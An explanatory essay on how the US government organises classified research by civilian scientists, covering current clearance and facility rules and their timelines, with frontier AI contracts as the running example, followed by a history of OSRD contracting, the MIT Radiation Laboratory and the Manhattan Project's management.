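# Classified AI research by civilian scientists, and how governments organise secret work

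## What makes research classified, and what does a civilian scientist need to do it?

Classified research is scientific or technical work whose content a government has formally restricted because its release would harm national security. Government staff do some of this work, but the people with the right skills often work for universities and companies, so the state has to share secrets with people it does not employ. The United States built the atomic bomb this way during the Second World War, and it now gives classified work to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

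Two sets of American rules govern classified research by civilian scientists. The first covers which information officials may make secret. Congress has legislated on parts of this, but presidents have set most of the policy by executive order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains. The second is a federal regulation on what companies and universities must do before the government shares a secret with them.

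### Who may classify, and on what ground

President Obama signed the current order, Executive Order 13526, in December 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the system, publishes it as *Classified National Security Information* (2009). An official may classify a piece of information only if four conditions hold together:

- The official has "original classification authority". The President and Vice President have it, as do the agency heads whom the President designates and the officials to whom they delegate it.
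- The United States government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced.
- The information falls into one of the order's categories, which include weapons, intelligence activities and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
- The official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

The condition about ownership and control matters most for a civilian scientist. The order normally doesn't cover research done with private money on private premises, although officials have sometimes tried other ways to make it secret. The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

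The classification level depends on how much damage the information's release could be expected to cause. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Executive Order 13526* (2010) uses Confidential for information whose release could cause "damage" to national security, Secret for "serious damage", and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". These tests may change. ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that an attendee at a public meeting in March 2026 asked what it would cost to abolish the Confidential level, and the officials promised only to pass the question on.

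The government always makes the original decision to classify information. A company's scientists classify "derivatively", by copying the markings of the secret material they use or following a guide in which the agency has listed what is secret and at what level. Much of the practical argument about secrecy in research is therefore about the guide. A guide for an AI contract might leave a model's architecture unclassified but classify its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as Secret once the company has trained it on Secret data. Every later version of those weights would then carry the same marking.

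### Need to know, compartments and nuclear data

A clearance alone does not give access to classified information. Under the order, a person may see a classified item only if they have been found eligible, have signed a non-disclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that their own task requires the item. A Top Secret clearance does not by itself entitle a physicist to read a Secret report on a neighbouring project.

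Compartmentalisation applies the same idea to a whole project, dividing it so that each group knows only its own part. Intelligence agencies do this formally with sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which mostly concerns their sources and methods. A person needs a separate approval to see each compartment. A special access programme is a classified programme with tighter access rules than its classification level requires. Only a few senior officials, including the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, may create one, and only after finding that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules would not protect it.

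Nuclear weapons information falls under a different law. Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and revised its definition in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions* defines the category as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. This information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government removes it from the category, so people call it "born secret". No official has to decide that a given document would do damage. The executive order has no similar rule, and no equivalent statute exists for AI.

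### What the employer needs

Companies and universities that do classified work must follow the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM). The current text is in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, enforces it for the military and 35 other agencies. *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit body, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that DCSA oversees 90 to 95 per cent of the government's classified contracts. In fiscal year 2025, DCSA had just over 470 people for this work, carried out more than 4,600 security reviews and recorded 815 violations.

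An employer mainly needs a facility clearance, the government's finding that it may hold classified contracts and material. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires the employer to be an American organisation with a record of lawful conduct and a real contractual need for classified information. Its senior manager and security officers must also hold clearances. The NISPOM has no separate process for universities, and ISOO's minutes record an industry complaint that DCSA judges a university's structure as if it were a company's.

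A firm with foreign owners can still qualify for classified work. It declares its foreign owners, directors, lenders and agreements on Form SF 328, and DCSA decides whether they give anyone abroad too much influence. If the foreign stake is small, a board resolution may be enough. If a foreign owner controls the firm, that owner may have to hand its votes to American citizens whom the government has approved. Some firms set up a separate subsidiary for government business, according to Cooley GO's *Facility security clearance basics*. Under certain of these arrangements, a foreign-controlled firm that needs Restricted Data or SCI must also get consent from the agency that controls the information, according to ISOO. The form itself is a burden for a company with investors and customers in many countries. Industry representatives said in March 2026 that one question, on agreements with foreign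 persons, took months of internal coordination to answer.

The employer also needs somewhere to keep the material. A government-approved safe is enough for a few documents. Anything that will not fit in one, such as a rack of computers, needs an "open storage area". Adamo Security's *Answers to frequently asked questions about 32 CFR Part 117* describes this as a facility built and accredited to store Secret and Top Secret information outside a safe. SCI requires a room built to the intelligence agencies' own stricter standard. The contract must also include a DD 254, a form in which the agency sets out the level of access, the place of work and the applicable classification guidance.

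### What the person needs

Only American citizens can get a personnel clearance, and the employer must check original or certified proof of citizenship. In rare cases, a non-citizen with an unusual and urgently needed skill can receive limited access, no higher than Secret. This exception matters in AI because so many of its researchers are foreign-born. People can't apply for a clearance on their own; an employer must put them forward for a job that requires access.

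The applicant fills in a long questionnaire. Investigators may then look into employment, finances, foreign contacts, travel, criminal conduct and drug use, and may interview neighbours, friends and family, according to a former CIA official in Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. Other officials, called adjudicators, weigh the findings and decide. The head of the Pentagon's appeals office told the March 2026 meeting that 98 per cent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. That figure includes people who already held a clearance, but not those the process deterred from applying.

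Clearance holders must report foreign contacts and foreign travel. Continuous automated checks of official records have replaced the fresh investigation they used to undergo every few years. The standard non-disclosure agreement binds signers for life, and if they are unsure whether something is classified, it requires them to ask an official before disclosing it.

Pre-publication review, in which a government office reads a text before its author releases it, builds on that promise. Anyone who signs the agreement for SCI must submit any writing that might contain or derive from such information. The Pentagon's review office also expects former contractors to submit what they write about defence information they had access to. While a classified contract runs, the NISPOM forbids the company to release even unclassified information about it without the agency's prior approval, so even a conference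 paper on an unclassified by-product of the work needs that approval. The courts have enforced these promises severely. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court took a former CIA officer's earnings from his book because he had not submitted it for review, although the government did not claim that the book contained secrets.

### A first Secret contract, step by step

If an AI company with no cleared staff wins a contract to adapt its model to a military agency's Secret data, it must take roughly these steps.

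1. **Sponsorship.** The company cannot request its own facility clearance, so the agency does it, sending DCSA a justification and the DD 254. DCSA publishes no time for this step, and mistakes are common: in March 2023 it was rejecting 53 per cent of sponsorship packages, according to *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, a guide on a job board for cleared workers.
2. **Company papers.** Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship it sends a welcome email, and the company has 20 days to file its governance documents, its SF 328 and the names of its key managers. In the same 2023 count DCSA rejected 70 per cent of the packages from companies seeking their first clearance.
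3. **Clearances for the managers.** The average Secret case from industry takes 197 days: 21 to start it, 59 to investigate and 117 to adjudicate. ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, reports these numbers from DCSA's latest briefing. A Top Secret case takes 243.
4. **The facility clearance.** DCSA settles any problem of foreign ownership and gives its decision on the company. It offers no average. Its own answer, which *Getting a Facility Clearance* quotes, is that it is "unable to provide a timeline due to many variables".
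5. **Clearances for the researchers.** These take another 197 days on average. The rule lets the company put forward employees who need access while it is bidding or negotiating at the same time as its managers. The rest normally wait until the company has its own clearance.
6. **A safe or a room.** Since January 2026 contractors have been able to approve their own open storage areas under DCSA's procedures, but no official figure shows how long a newly cleared company needs. Even a safe can be slow to get, as one firm found when it spent over a year on the paperwork to replace an old one.
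7. **A classified computer system.** DCSA takes 64 days on average to assess and authorise one, against a limit of 90.
8. **Briefing and access.** Each researcher receives security training, signs the non-disclosure agreement and gets the material that the task requires.

If every researcher's case could run alongside the managers', the clearances alone would take about six and a half months. If the researchers had to wait until the managers were cleared, the two rounds would take 394 days, or about thirteen months, with the room and the computer dealt with during the second round. Neither estimate includes time for the agency's own preparation, rejected paperwork or talks about foreign ownership.

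The usual way to shorten the wait is interim eligibility, which DCSA can grant on the early checks while the investigation continues. An interim Secret clearance gives access to most Secret material, but not to Restricted Data, SCI or special access programmes. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the body that oversees vetting across the government, estimates that about 80 per cent of workers start on a similar preliminary decision, though only about half of the agencies had supplied data. A company does not need to build its own secure facilities if its staff work at the agency's site. A pilot programme also lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems.

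The 12 to 18 month wait for facility accreditation that industry complains about probably does not apply to this company. The slide reporting the complaint attributes the wait to a backlog at a single accrediting organisation, and the accompanying discussion was about the intelligence agencies' standard for secure rooms. The wait would be more of a concern for an AI company that moved from Secret work to sensitive compartmented information (SCI).

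All these figures are less reliable than they look. DCSA used to report only the fastest 90 per cent of cases, and on that measure ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gave 156 days for a Secret clearance in industry early in the fiscal year. The 197-day figure is an average of all cases, so the difference does not show that the process slowed by 41 days. The Performance Accountability Council still uses the old measure, and its figure of 40 days for a Secret-level investigation excludes the slowest tenth of cases and all adjudication time. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, found that the council had changed one quarter's government-wide Secret figure from 104 days to 92 without comment. When GAO checked agencies' timeliness data, it found 86 per cent of them inaccurate, a third of them by 20 per cent or more, mostly because of a faulty calculation method that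 officials say they have since revised.

### Five questions of control

Clearances determine who may see a secret, but not how the state and the scientists' employer divide power over the work. Governments have divided it in very different ways. These arrangements can be compared by asking the same five questions about each, and the ordinary contract in the example illustrates one set of answers.

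- **Who owns the facility and the results?** The company owns its premises. The contract divides the rights in what it produces there, and the agency usually gets broad permission to use what it paid for.
- **Who employs the scientists?** The company hires, pays and dismisses them, but the government can end their part in the work by withdrawing their clearances.
- **Who sets the research?** The agency defines the task, and the company chooses most of the methods.
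- **Who decides on publication?** The agency does, for anything that concerns the contract.
- **Who decides on use?** The agency does, within whatever limits the company has managed to write into the contract.

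## How did universities and companies do secret research for the government in 1940–45?

Before the Second World War, the American government paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture. Foundations and industry supported most academic science, and many academics feared that public money would restrict their freedom. The government had no standard research contract, so a small group of science administrators had to devise one in the summer of 1940, before the United States entered the war.

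Vannevar Bush led the group. He was an engineer, a former vice president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organisation. On 12 June he took President Roosevelt a proposal to put civilian scientists to work on weapons, and Roosevelt approved it. The resulting National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) had eight members, including the presidents of MIT and Harvard, the head of Bell Labs and one representative each from the Army and the Navy. Formally it belonged to the Council of National Defense, an inactive body created in 1916. That status gave the committee the power to sign contracts and easy access to presidential funds, as Owens explains in *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (1994).

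At its first meeting, on 2 July 1940, the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) decided to contract out research instead of doing it itself. Most of the work stayed with universities and companies, whereas in the First World War the government had taken scientists out of their laboratories. In June 1941 Roosevelt placed NDRC inside a larger agency under Vannevar Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medical research and had more money for turning results into equipment. OSRD had about 1,500 staff at its peak, well under half as many as the largest laboratory it funded.

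Gross and Sampat's *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022) is the fullest recent account of how the Office worked. They rely partly on histories by the people who ran the Office, and warn that those people had their own policies to defend.

### One contract, from proposal to publication

Ideas for weapons projects could come from the Office's own scientists, the armed services or an Allied government. A small section of civilian specialists turned an idea into a proposal with a plan, a cost, a timetable and a list of possible contractors. The committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision, immediately if the matter was urgent. In medicine, laboratories sent in their own proposals, and panels of outside researchers graded them.

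The committee surveyed the universities' staff, facilities and current research to find contractors. It preferred institutions that needed the fewest new people and the least new equipment, and it put speed and quality ahead of keeping costs down or spreading the money evenly.

The contractor promised to investigate a stated problem and send the committee a final report by a certain date, but the contract did not specify the method. Bush later defended this arrangement in a letter to Senator Harley Kilgore, which Owens quotes. He argued that the government could not write specifications or ask for competing bids because nobody could know in advance what the research would find or cost. The government paid the contractor whether or not the research succeeded. Contracts ran for short periods, often six months, on the understanding that the Office would extend them if the work went well. Contractors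 almost always started on a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract.

The Office paid the direct costs of the work and an allowance for overhead, which is a project's share of the institution's building and administration costs. It aimed for contractors to make neither a profit nor a loss. Paying overhead was new for the government, and it made the work affordable for universities that would otherwise have had to subsidise it.

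Patents caused more trouble. The committee's first patent clause, later known as the "short form", let the government alone decide whether to patent an invention and who would own it. Officials reasoned that the public should own what it had paid for, but several companies refused to sign. Stewart (1948), the Office's secretary, explained their complaint in *Organizing scientific research for war*. The government was asking them to lend their best people, at cost, for work close to their own business. They might then be unable to use an invention their own staff had made, while a competitor held a government licence for it.

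After long negotiations, NDRC wrote a second clause, the "long form". It gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention and gave the government a permanent, royalty-free licence for military and national defence purposes. NDRC had wanted a licence for all government uses but failed to get it. The contractor had to report every invention. If it chose not to patent one, the government could do so, and the contractor kept a free licence to use it.

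The Office still generally used the short form where the government supplied much of the equipment, staff or training, as it did for radar at MIT, rockets at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and submarine detection at Columbia. Most medical contracts also used the short form. The first contracts on atomic fission had the long form, but the Office converted them to the short form once a bomb looked possible. The Patent Office issued secrecy orders on most of the nuclear patent applications.

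Universities ran security on their own campuses, training staff carefully and sometimes posting armed guards. Killian (1982), in *A Brief Analysis of University Research and Development Efforts*, calls their record admirable but does not explain who investigated individual scientists. He was a former president of MIT and relied mainly on the Office's official historian, so neither was neutral. Divisions within NDRC shared only the information that the work required, in effect a need-to-know rule.

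Researchers on a weapons contract submitted a final report to the committee and usually could not publish their results during the war. In a November 1944 letter, which Bush printed in his 1945 report on postwar science, Roosevelt wrote that the Office had done its work "in the utmost secrecy". Office-funded research produced more than 10,000 technical reports and about 2,500 scientific articles, mainly on medical research. In his report, Bush asked the government to lift the restrictions promptly and set up a board to control the release of results. The Library of Congress now holds tens of thousands of the Office's items, according to its page on *The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) Collection*. Some were always open, and the government has declassified the rest.

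### The MIT Radiation Laboratory

Radar locates distant objects by the radio waves they reflect. Before the war, engineers could not make microwave radar, which uses very short wavelengths, work well enough for military use. In the autumn of 1940 a British scientific mission brought the United States the cavity magnetron, which generates powerful microwaves. NDRC set up a laboratory to exploit it.

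NDRC chose MIT for the laboratory. MIT already had a few scientists with microwave experience and could attract more, and it was close to the ocean and to Boston's airport, where they could test the equipment. NDRC picked the name "Radiation Laboratory" to disguise the work. About 20 scientists started on 10 November 1940 under Lee DuBridge, a physicist from the University of Rochester, several months before MIT and NDRC finalised a contract. By January they were testing radar sets on the roofs of MIT buildings, and in February the Army asked them for experimental sets for its aircraft.

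The laboratory had about 4,000 people at its peak, most of them in one building. According to Killian, they came from 69 academic institutions. Someone suggested dividing the work among several universities because the laboratory had grown too large. NDRC refused, saying this would reduce efficiency and make security and coordination harder. It did move the group that worked on jamming enemy radar to a separate laboratory at Harvard. That group had different aims and security requirements, and it grew to about 800 people.

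As well as supplying designs, the laboratory's staff went to bases and to the front, where they explored how to use radar in combat, solved installation problems and trained operators. The Office had found that military testers who worked without experts often misused new equipment or drew the wrong conclusions from a trial. Relations between the Office and the services were sometimes difficult. The Naval Research Laboratory saw NDRC as a competitor, and liaison officers changed so often that civilian scientists had to keep starting again with new ones.

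Companies made most of the radar sets. Bell Labs, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Sperry Gyroscope supplied components from the beginning and exchanged technical staff with the laboratory. The original plan was to give manufacturers a working model and let them produce it in quantity, but few had the experience. Instead, a company sent engineers to the laboratory to learn about the device and prepare drawings. Prototypes and tests came next, then a production line. The company, the laboratory and the service that had ordered the sets met often to settle the design, schedule and subcontractors. Late in the war, company engineers often worked on a device from the start, and the scientists followed it into the factory.

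By 1945 the armed services had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar. The laboratory had cost about $100 million and supported research and development on more than 100 systems.

The laboratory and most secret projects on campuses closed soon after the war. Killian explains that the scientists wanted to return to work that they and their graduate students could do in complete freedom, and that nearly all universities banned secret research on campus. The scientists had accepted secrecy as an emergency measure, so their willingness to work under it in wartime is weak evidence that they would have accepted it for longer.

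### Where the money went

The Office spent over $536 million on research and development, roughly $9 billion in 2022 dollars. Gross and Sampat first counted more than 2,500 contracts, but the dataset they later built from the Office's records has 2,254, with 461 contractors. A few institutions received most of the money, according to their figures for the four largest university contractors and the two largest companies.

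| Contractor | Contract value | Share of the Office's research spending |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | $106.8 million | 23.1% |
| Caltech | $76.6 million | 16.6% |
| Harvard | $29.1 million | 6.3% |
| Columbia | $27.1 million | 5.9% |
| Western Electric | $15.2 million | 3.3% |
| General Electric | $7.6 million | 1.6% |

The ten largest university contractors received 61.5 per cent of the total and the ten largest companies 12.5 per cent.

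During the war, Senator Kilgore, a Democrat from West Virginia, objected that the Office favoured big business and a handful of elite universities, left out small firms and independent inventors, and let contractors turn publicly funded results into private property. He believed this slowed the development of technology and concentrated its benefits. In 1944 he proposed a National Science Foundation that would spread research money widely and keep the patents publicly owned.

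The figures support Kilgore on the universities more than on business. His patent complaint applied mainly to companies, because the radar and rocket laboratories at MIT and Caltech, which together received over a third of the money, normally worked under the short form. Money for MIT also went to scientists from the many other institutions that had people at the Radiation Laboratory. NDRC's leaders expected the criticism and accepted it because they wanted to move quickly. Kilgore claimed that a broader programme would have produced weapons faster, but this remains untested because nobody ran one.

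### The long-run effects

Kilgore's worry about who would benefit can be checked against what happened after the war. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, linked the Office's contracts to American patent records and divided the country into "clusters", each of which was one field of technology in one county. For each cluster they calculated the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that the Office had funded. They then estimated, for every year from 1931 to 1970, how closely that wartime share tracked the number of patents:

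ln(patents in year *t*) = β*ₜ* × ln(wartime share) + cluster effect + year effect + error

The cluster effect removes permanent differences between places and fields, and the year effect removes changes common to all clusters. The coefficient β*ₜ* then shows whether clusters with more wartime funding pulled ahead in year *t*.

Clusters with a larger wartime share did not pull ahead before 1940. Their patenting jumped during the war, fell briefly, then began a long rise. A cluster with twice the wartime share had about 20 per cent more patents by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970, relative to prewar levels. In Middlesex County, the home of MIT and Harvard, electronics and communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back, and by 1960 stood at ten times their prewar level. New companies and jobs followed in related industries. Gross and Sampat attribute the growth to firms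 and inventors who gathered where the research had been done. It did not come mainly from the wartime contractors or from direct follow-ups to their inventions. Later federal funding helped, but the growth did not depend on it.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the Office did not choose its contractors at random, so it might have picked places that were about to grow anyway. The similar trends before 1940 make this less likely, as does the fact that the Office tended to choose projects for their immediate military use. A second weakness is that one place could gain at another's expense, for example when an inventor moved to Massachusetts. The method therefore measures the growing gap between the favoured clusters and the rest, which is close to what Kilgore feared. But American patenting also rose relative to foreign patenting in the fields the Office had funded, which suggests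 that the country as a whole gained.

The study compares places that received different amounts of money under the same system, so it cannot show whether contracts worked better than government laboratories would have, or what harm the secrecy did.

### Who controlled the work?

The five questions of control had these answers under the Office's contracts:

- **Who owned the facility and the results?** Universities and companies generally used their own premises. Ownership of an invention depended on the patent clause.
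- **Who employed the scientists?** The contractor did, but the Office had some hold over them because it handled the deferment of their military service.
- **Who set the research?** Civilian scientists inside the government chose the problems with advice from officers, and the contractor chose the methods.
- **Who decided on publication?** The government did for secret work, and medical researchers had more freedom.
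- **Who decided on use?** The armed services did. Bush could advise them as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's committee on new weapons.

Much of the scientists' influence depended on Bush, who had Roosevelt's trust and could go to him directly when the services or other agencies resisted. Owens argues that the contract system later undermined the civilian oversight Bush wanted. Contracts let the government mobilise private institutions quickly, but they were also easy to multiply, and after the war they spread beyond anyone's control. The Office had already given up its most important project during the war. It transferred its fission contracts to the Army in May 1943, once the bomb had become mainly a matter of engineering and production.

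## How was the Manhattan Project organised?

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, with British help, between 1942 and 1945. It began as a set of university contracts much like those for radar, but building a bomb required factories as well as laboratories. The bomb's explosive had to be a material whose atoms split and release particles that split further atoms in a chain reaction. Physicists had two candidates, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers could separate it only by exploiting a tiny difference in weight. Plutonium was a new element that forms when uranium sits in a nuclear reactor, then called a "pile".

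### Why the Army took over

Civilians ran the work for more than two years. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee in October 1939, and its first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000. The committee then passed to NDRC and later became a section of OSRD, codenamed S-1. Bush doubted that a bomb would matter in the war until he saw a draft report in July 1941 by a British group, the MAUD Committee, which estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's official history, calls this the turning point. In October Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production without permission.

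In December 1941 Bush told the other leaders that the Army should take over from OSRD when full-scale construction started, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's first public account of the project. That point came on 23 May 1942, when the heads of S-1 recommended full production planning for four methods at once. The Army Corps of Engineers knew how to buy land, find scarce materials and manage builders, and OSRD did not. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* explains that the scientists in charge also believed the Army could enforce secrecy better than any other body in wartime. Under the division Bush negotiated, the Corps received about $54 million of the proposed 1943 budget for engineering, materials and sites, and S-1 kept about $30 million for university research and pilot plants.

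The new arrangement worked badly at first. Colonel James Marshall set up the Manhattan Engineer District in New York in August 1942, but he put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. Nobody had the authority to settle disagreements between him and S-1. In September the Army put Leslie Groves in charge, an engineer who had managed the building of the Pentagon. Within two days he got the Tennessee site and a higher priority for materials.

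### From the President to the sites

Roosevelt left broad policy to a Top Policy Group of Vice President Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army's chief of staff George Marshall, Bush, and Bush's deputy James Conant, who was president of Harvard. On 23 September 1942 Stimson and the others created a smaller Military Policy Committee to direct the project. Bush was its chairman and Conant his alternate, and a general and an admiral represented the Army and Navy. In its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), published by the National Security Archive, the committee said it had general charge of developing and making the bombs and of the plans for using them.

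Groves carried out the committee's decisions. The committee's report also lists him as a member, but a letter he signed two months later does not. Below him, a district engineer managed the contracts. Colonel Marshall held this post until August 1943, followed by Colonel Kenneth Nichols. Army officers called area engineers represented the district at the main sites.

Bush hoped the committee would give scientists a better hearing than they had had while S-1 and the Army worked side by side. Civilians chaired the committee, but the Army controlled the money, land and contracts. *Roosevelt's letter to Groves* (Roosevelt, June 1943) describes the work as being under Groves's "immediate supervision" and the "general direction" of Bush's committee.

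### Several routes at once

The S-1 leaders recommended four production methods in May 1942 because they could not tell which would work. Three were ways to separate uranium-235. In gaseous diffusion, uranium gas passes through a barrier with millions of microscopic holes, which the lighter atoms cross slightly more easily. The electromagnetic method bends a beam of charged uranium atoms with a magnet, so that the two kinds land in different places. The centrifuge method separates them by spinning the gas. The fourth method was the pile, which makes plutonium. In November the Military Policy Committee dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing, and decided to build the other three at full scale without pilot plants.

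On 28 December 1942 Roosevelt approved the plants. The committee's report had put the cost of the whole programme at about $400 million, though Gosling gives $500 million for the version that Bush sent to the President. By the end of the war Groves had spent about $2.2 billion, roughly four times what OSRD spent on all its research. In its most expensive year the project used about 0.4 per cent of American GDP. Its workforce peaked in mid-1944 at nearly 130,000 people, most of them in construction. Planners had expected about 13,000 people to live on the Tennessee site, but they soon raised the estimate for its new town, Oak Ridge, to between 40,000 and 45,000. By the end of the war the site was using one-seventh of the electricity produced in the country.

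The committee predicted the schedule much more accurately than the cost. It thought there was an extremely small chance of regular bomb production before June 1944, a somewhat better one before January 1945 and a good one by the middle of 1945. The first test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, 30 and a half months after Roosevelt's approval. Groves kept close to the schedule by spending more and by ordering equipment before its design was finished. In January 1943 he stunned the contractors for the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, by demanding 96 working separation tanks by July and 500 by the end of the year, although the scientists were still changing the tanks' design. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury for the magnet windings.

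Skipping the pilot plants caused problems. Rust and sediment shorted the first magnets at Y-12, and in December 1943 Groves shut down the first set of tanks and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The first four sets did not run together until April 1944, four months late. The gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, was in worse trouble, because nobody could make a good enough barrier for it. Groves then turned to thermal diffusion, a fourth separation method that Bush and Conant had set aside in 1942. It uses heat to draw the lighter atoms to one side of a pipe. The physicist Philip Abelson had kept developing it for the Navy, and Oppenheimer, the director of the bomb laboratory, told Groves about it in April 1944. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to build a plant with 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's.

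Groves had kept several routes open in case all but one failed. None of the uranium plants could produce the material for a bomb alone, so he had to combine them, feeding the slightly enriched output of one into the next. The uranium from Oak Ridge went into the bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Plutonium from the reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, went into the July test and the Nagasaki bomb. Choosing a single method in 1942 might have saved hundreds of millions of dollars, but it might also have left the United States without a bomb by August 1945.

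Fear of Germany justified the expense. The Military Policy Committee thought it "entirely possible" that Germany was six months to a year ahead, but admitted that it had almost no real information and that its comparisons were close to pure speculation. Gosling concludes that German scientists were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. The Allies did not establish how little progress Germany had made until late 1944, when an intelligence mission called Alsos examined captured German research.

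### Who controlled the laboratories and plants?

Researchers worked on the project at several universities, including Columbia and the University of California at Berkeley, but Groves relied on three kinds of arrangement for the main work.

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed and assembled the bombs. The government acquired the land, and the University of California employed the scientists under a contract with the War Department. Groves and Conant (1943), in *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*, told J. Robert Oppenheimer, the Berkeley physicist who directed the laboratory, that the contract's terms would be much like those of the usual OSRD contract. Oppenheimer was responsible for the science and for maintaining secrecy among his civilian staff and their families. An Army commanding officer, who reported directly to Groves, was responsible for the soldiers, the guards and decent living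 conditions. The Military Policy Committee set the laboratory's goals and left the methods to Oppenheimer. Conant was to advise him on research and give him access to scientists elsewhere.

The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago worked on plutonium and the pile. Its director, Arthur Compton, had a good deal of freedom at first. He let Enrico Fermi's group build the first pile in a racket court under the stands of the university's sports ground, in the middle of the city, without telling S-1's executive committee or Groves. When they found out, Groves and a group of scientists took several days to satisfy themselves that the danger was small. Fermi's pile produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942. By then the Chicago scientists knew, to their disappointment, that a company would build and run the production plants based on their work.

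That company was DuPont, the chemical manufacturer. Its managers told Groves in the autumn of 1942 that mass production of plutonium by 1945 was possible only under the best circumstances, and unlikely even then. They accepted on patriotic grounds after Roosevelt called the company's president, Walter Carpenter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" for its profits in the First World War, so it refused to profit this time. The government paid all its costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar, and kept every patent. Carpenter also said that DuPont did not intend to stay in the atomic weapons business after the war, as Hagley's *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records* explains.

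In return DuPont asked for protection against losses, which was worth far more than the fee. The Military Policy Committee recommended that the government bear all the costs of such contracts and defend any lawsuits arising from the work. Its members had in mind claims that might come many years later and be hard to disprove. They also mentioned a very slight chance of an accident that would destroy all life over a large area, a risk no company could have insured itself against. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the government took so long to close the contract that DuPont received its one-dollar fee only shortly before agreeing to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb on the same terms.

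Three DuPont employees also sat on the committee that reviewed all the methods in November 1942 under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer from MIT. They had a reason to favour their employer's part of the project, but the committee ranked gaseous diffusion first, ahead of the piles that DuPont was to build. The committee also advised Groves to hire experienced operators for every plant and to give them "full responsibility and corresponding authority".

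He followed this advice in Tennessee. Stone & Webster, a Boston engineering firm, designed and built the Y-12 plant, and Tennessee Eastman operated it. Union Carbide operated K-25. Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who had adapted the electromagnetic method for large-scale use, supplied data and designs and kept pressing for improvements, but the operators also influenced the engineering. Tennessee Eastman decided to lay out the second-stage tanks in rectangles instead of ovals, partly to simplify maintenance, and Lawrence's staff had to redo their calculations to fit. Groves settled the arguments, usually by asking what could be ready in time.

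| | Los Alamos | Chicago | Main production plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner of the site** | Government | Largely the university | Government |
| **Employer** | University of California | University of Chicago | DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Union Carbide |
| **Who set the goals** | Military Policy Committee | S-1 at first, then Groves and the committee | Groves, including output and deadlines |
| **Who chose the methods** | Oppenheimer and his staff | Compton and his staff | Company engineers, using the laboratories' research |

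The Army controlled what anyone could release, and the President decided whether to use the bomb. None of the employers had authority over either.

### The dispute over uniforms

Groves originally wanted the Los Alamos scientists to join the Army. Oppenheimer agreed, but changed his mind while recruiting. He needed experienced nuclear physicists, and many of the best were already working on radar at MIT as civilian university employees. They had no reason to leave for a worse offer.

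On 30 January 1943 Oppenheimer met several of the physicists, including Robert Bacher of Cornell and I. I. Rabi, the deputy director of the radar laboratory, at the Biltmore Hotel in New York. According to Seidel's *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, Bacher asked who would have final authority over the laboratory, and it took some time to get the answer out of Oppenheimer. When the physicists learned that they would be commissioned officers, Bacher recalled, "we were horrified".

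Their objection was partly about morale. Bacher and his Cornell colleague Hans Bethe had worked with Army officers on radar, and both thought a military regime would be too rigid for research. But their main argument was about scientific autonomy. An officer must obey a superior's order, so the whole laboratory would have to follow any Army instruction, whatever its scientists thought. Oppenheimer warned Conant that the physicists were united, and that if the Army refused, the men at MIT would stay there and others who had already agreed to come would reconsider.

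Groves would not give up military control entirely, so he and Conant offered a compromise in their letter of 25 February 1943. At first, during experimental studies, the laboratory would be "on a strictly civilian basis". Once it began large and dangerous experiments, which would not be before 1 January 1944, the scientific and engineering staff would be officers. Civilians could expect to be offered commissions then, but would not have to accept them. Groves and Conant gave danger and security as their reasons for the change. They allowed Oppenheimer to show the letter to the people he was trying to recruit.

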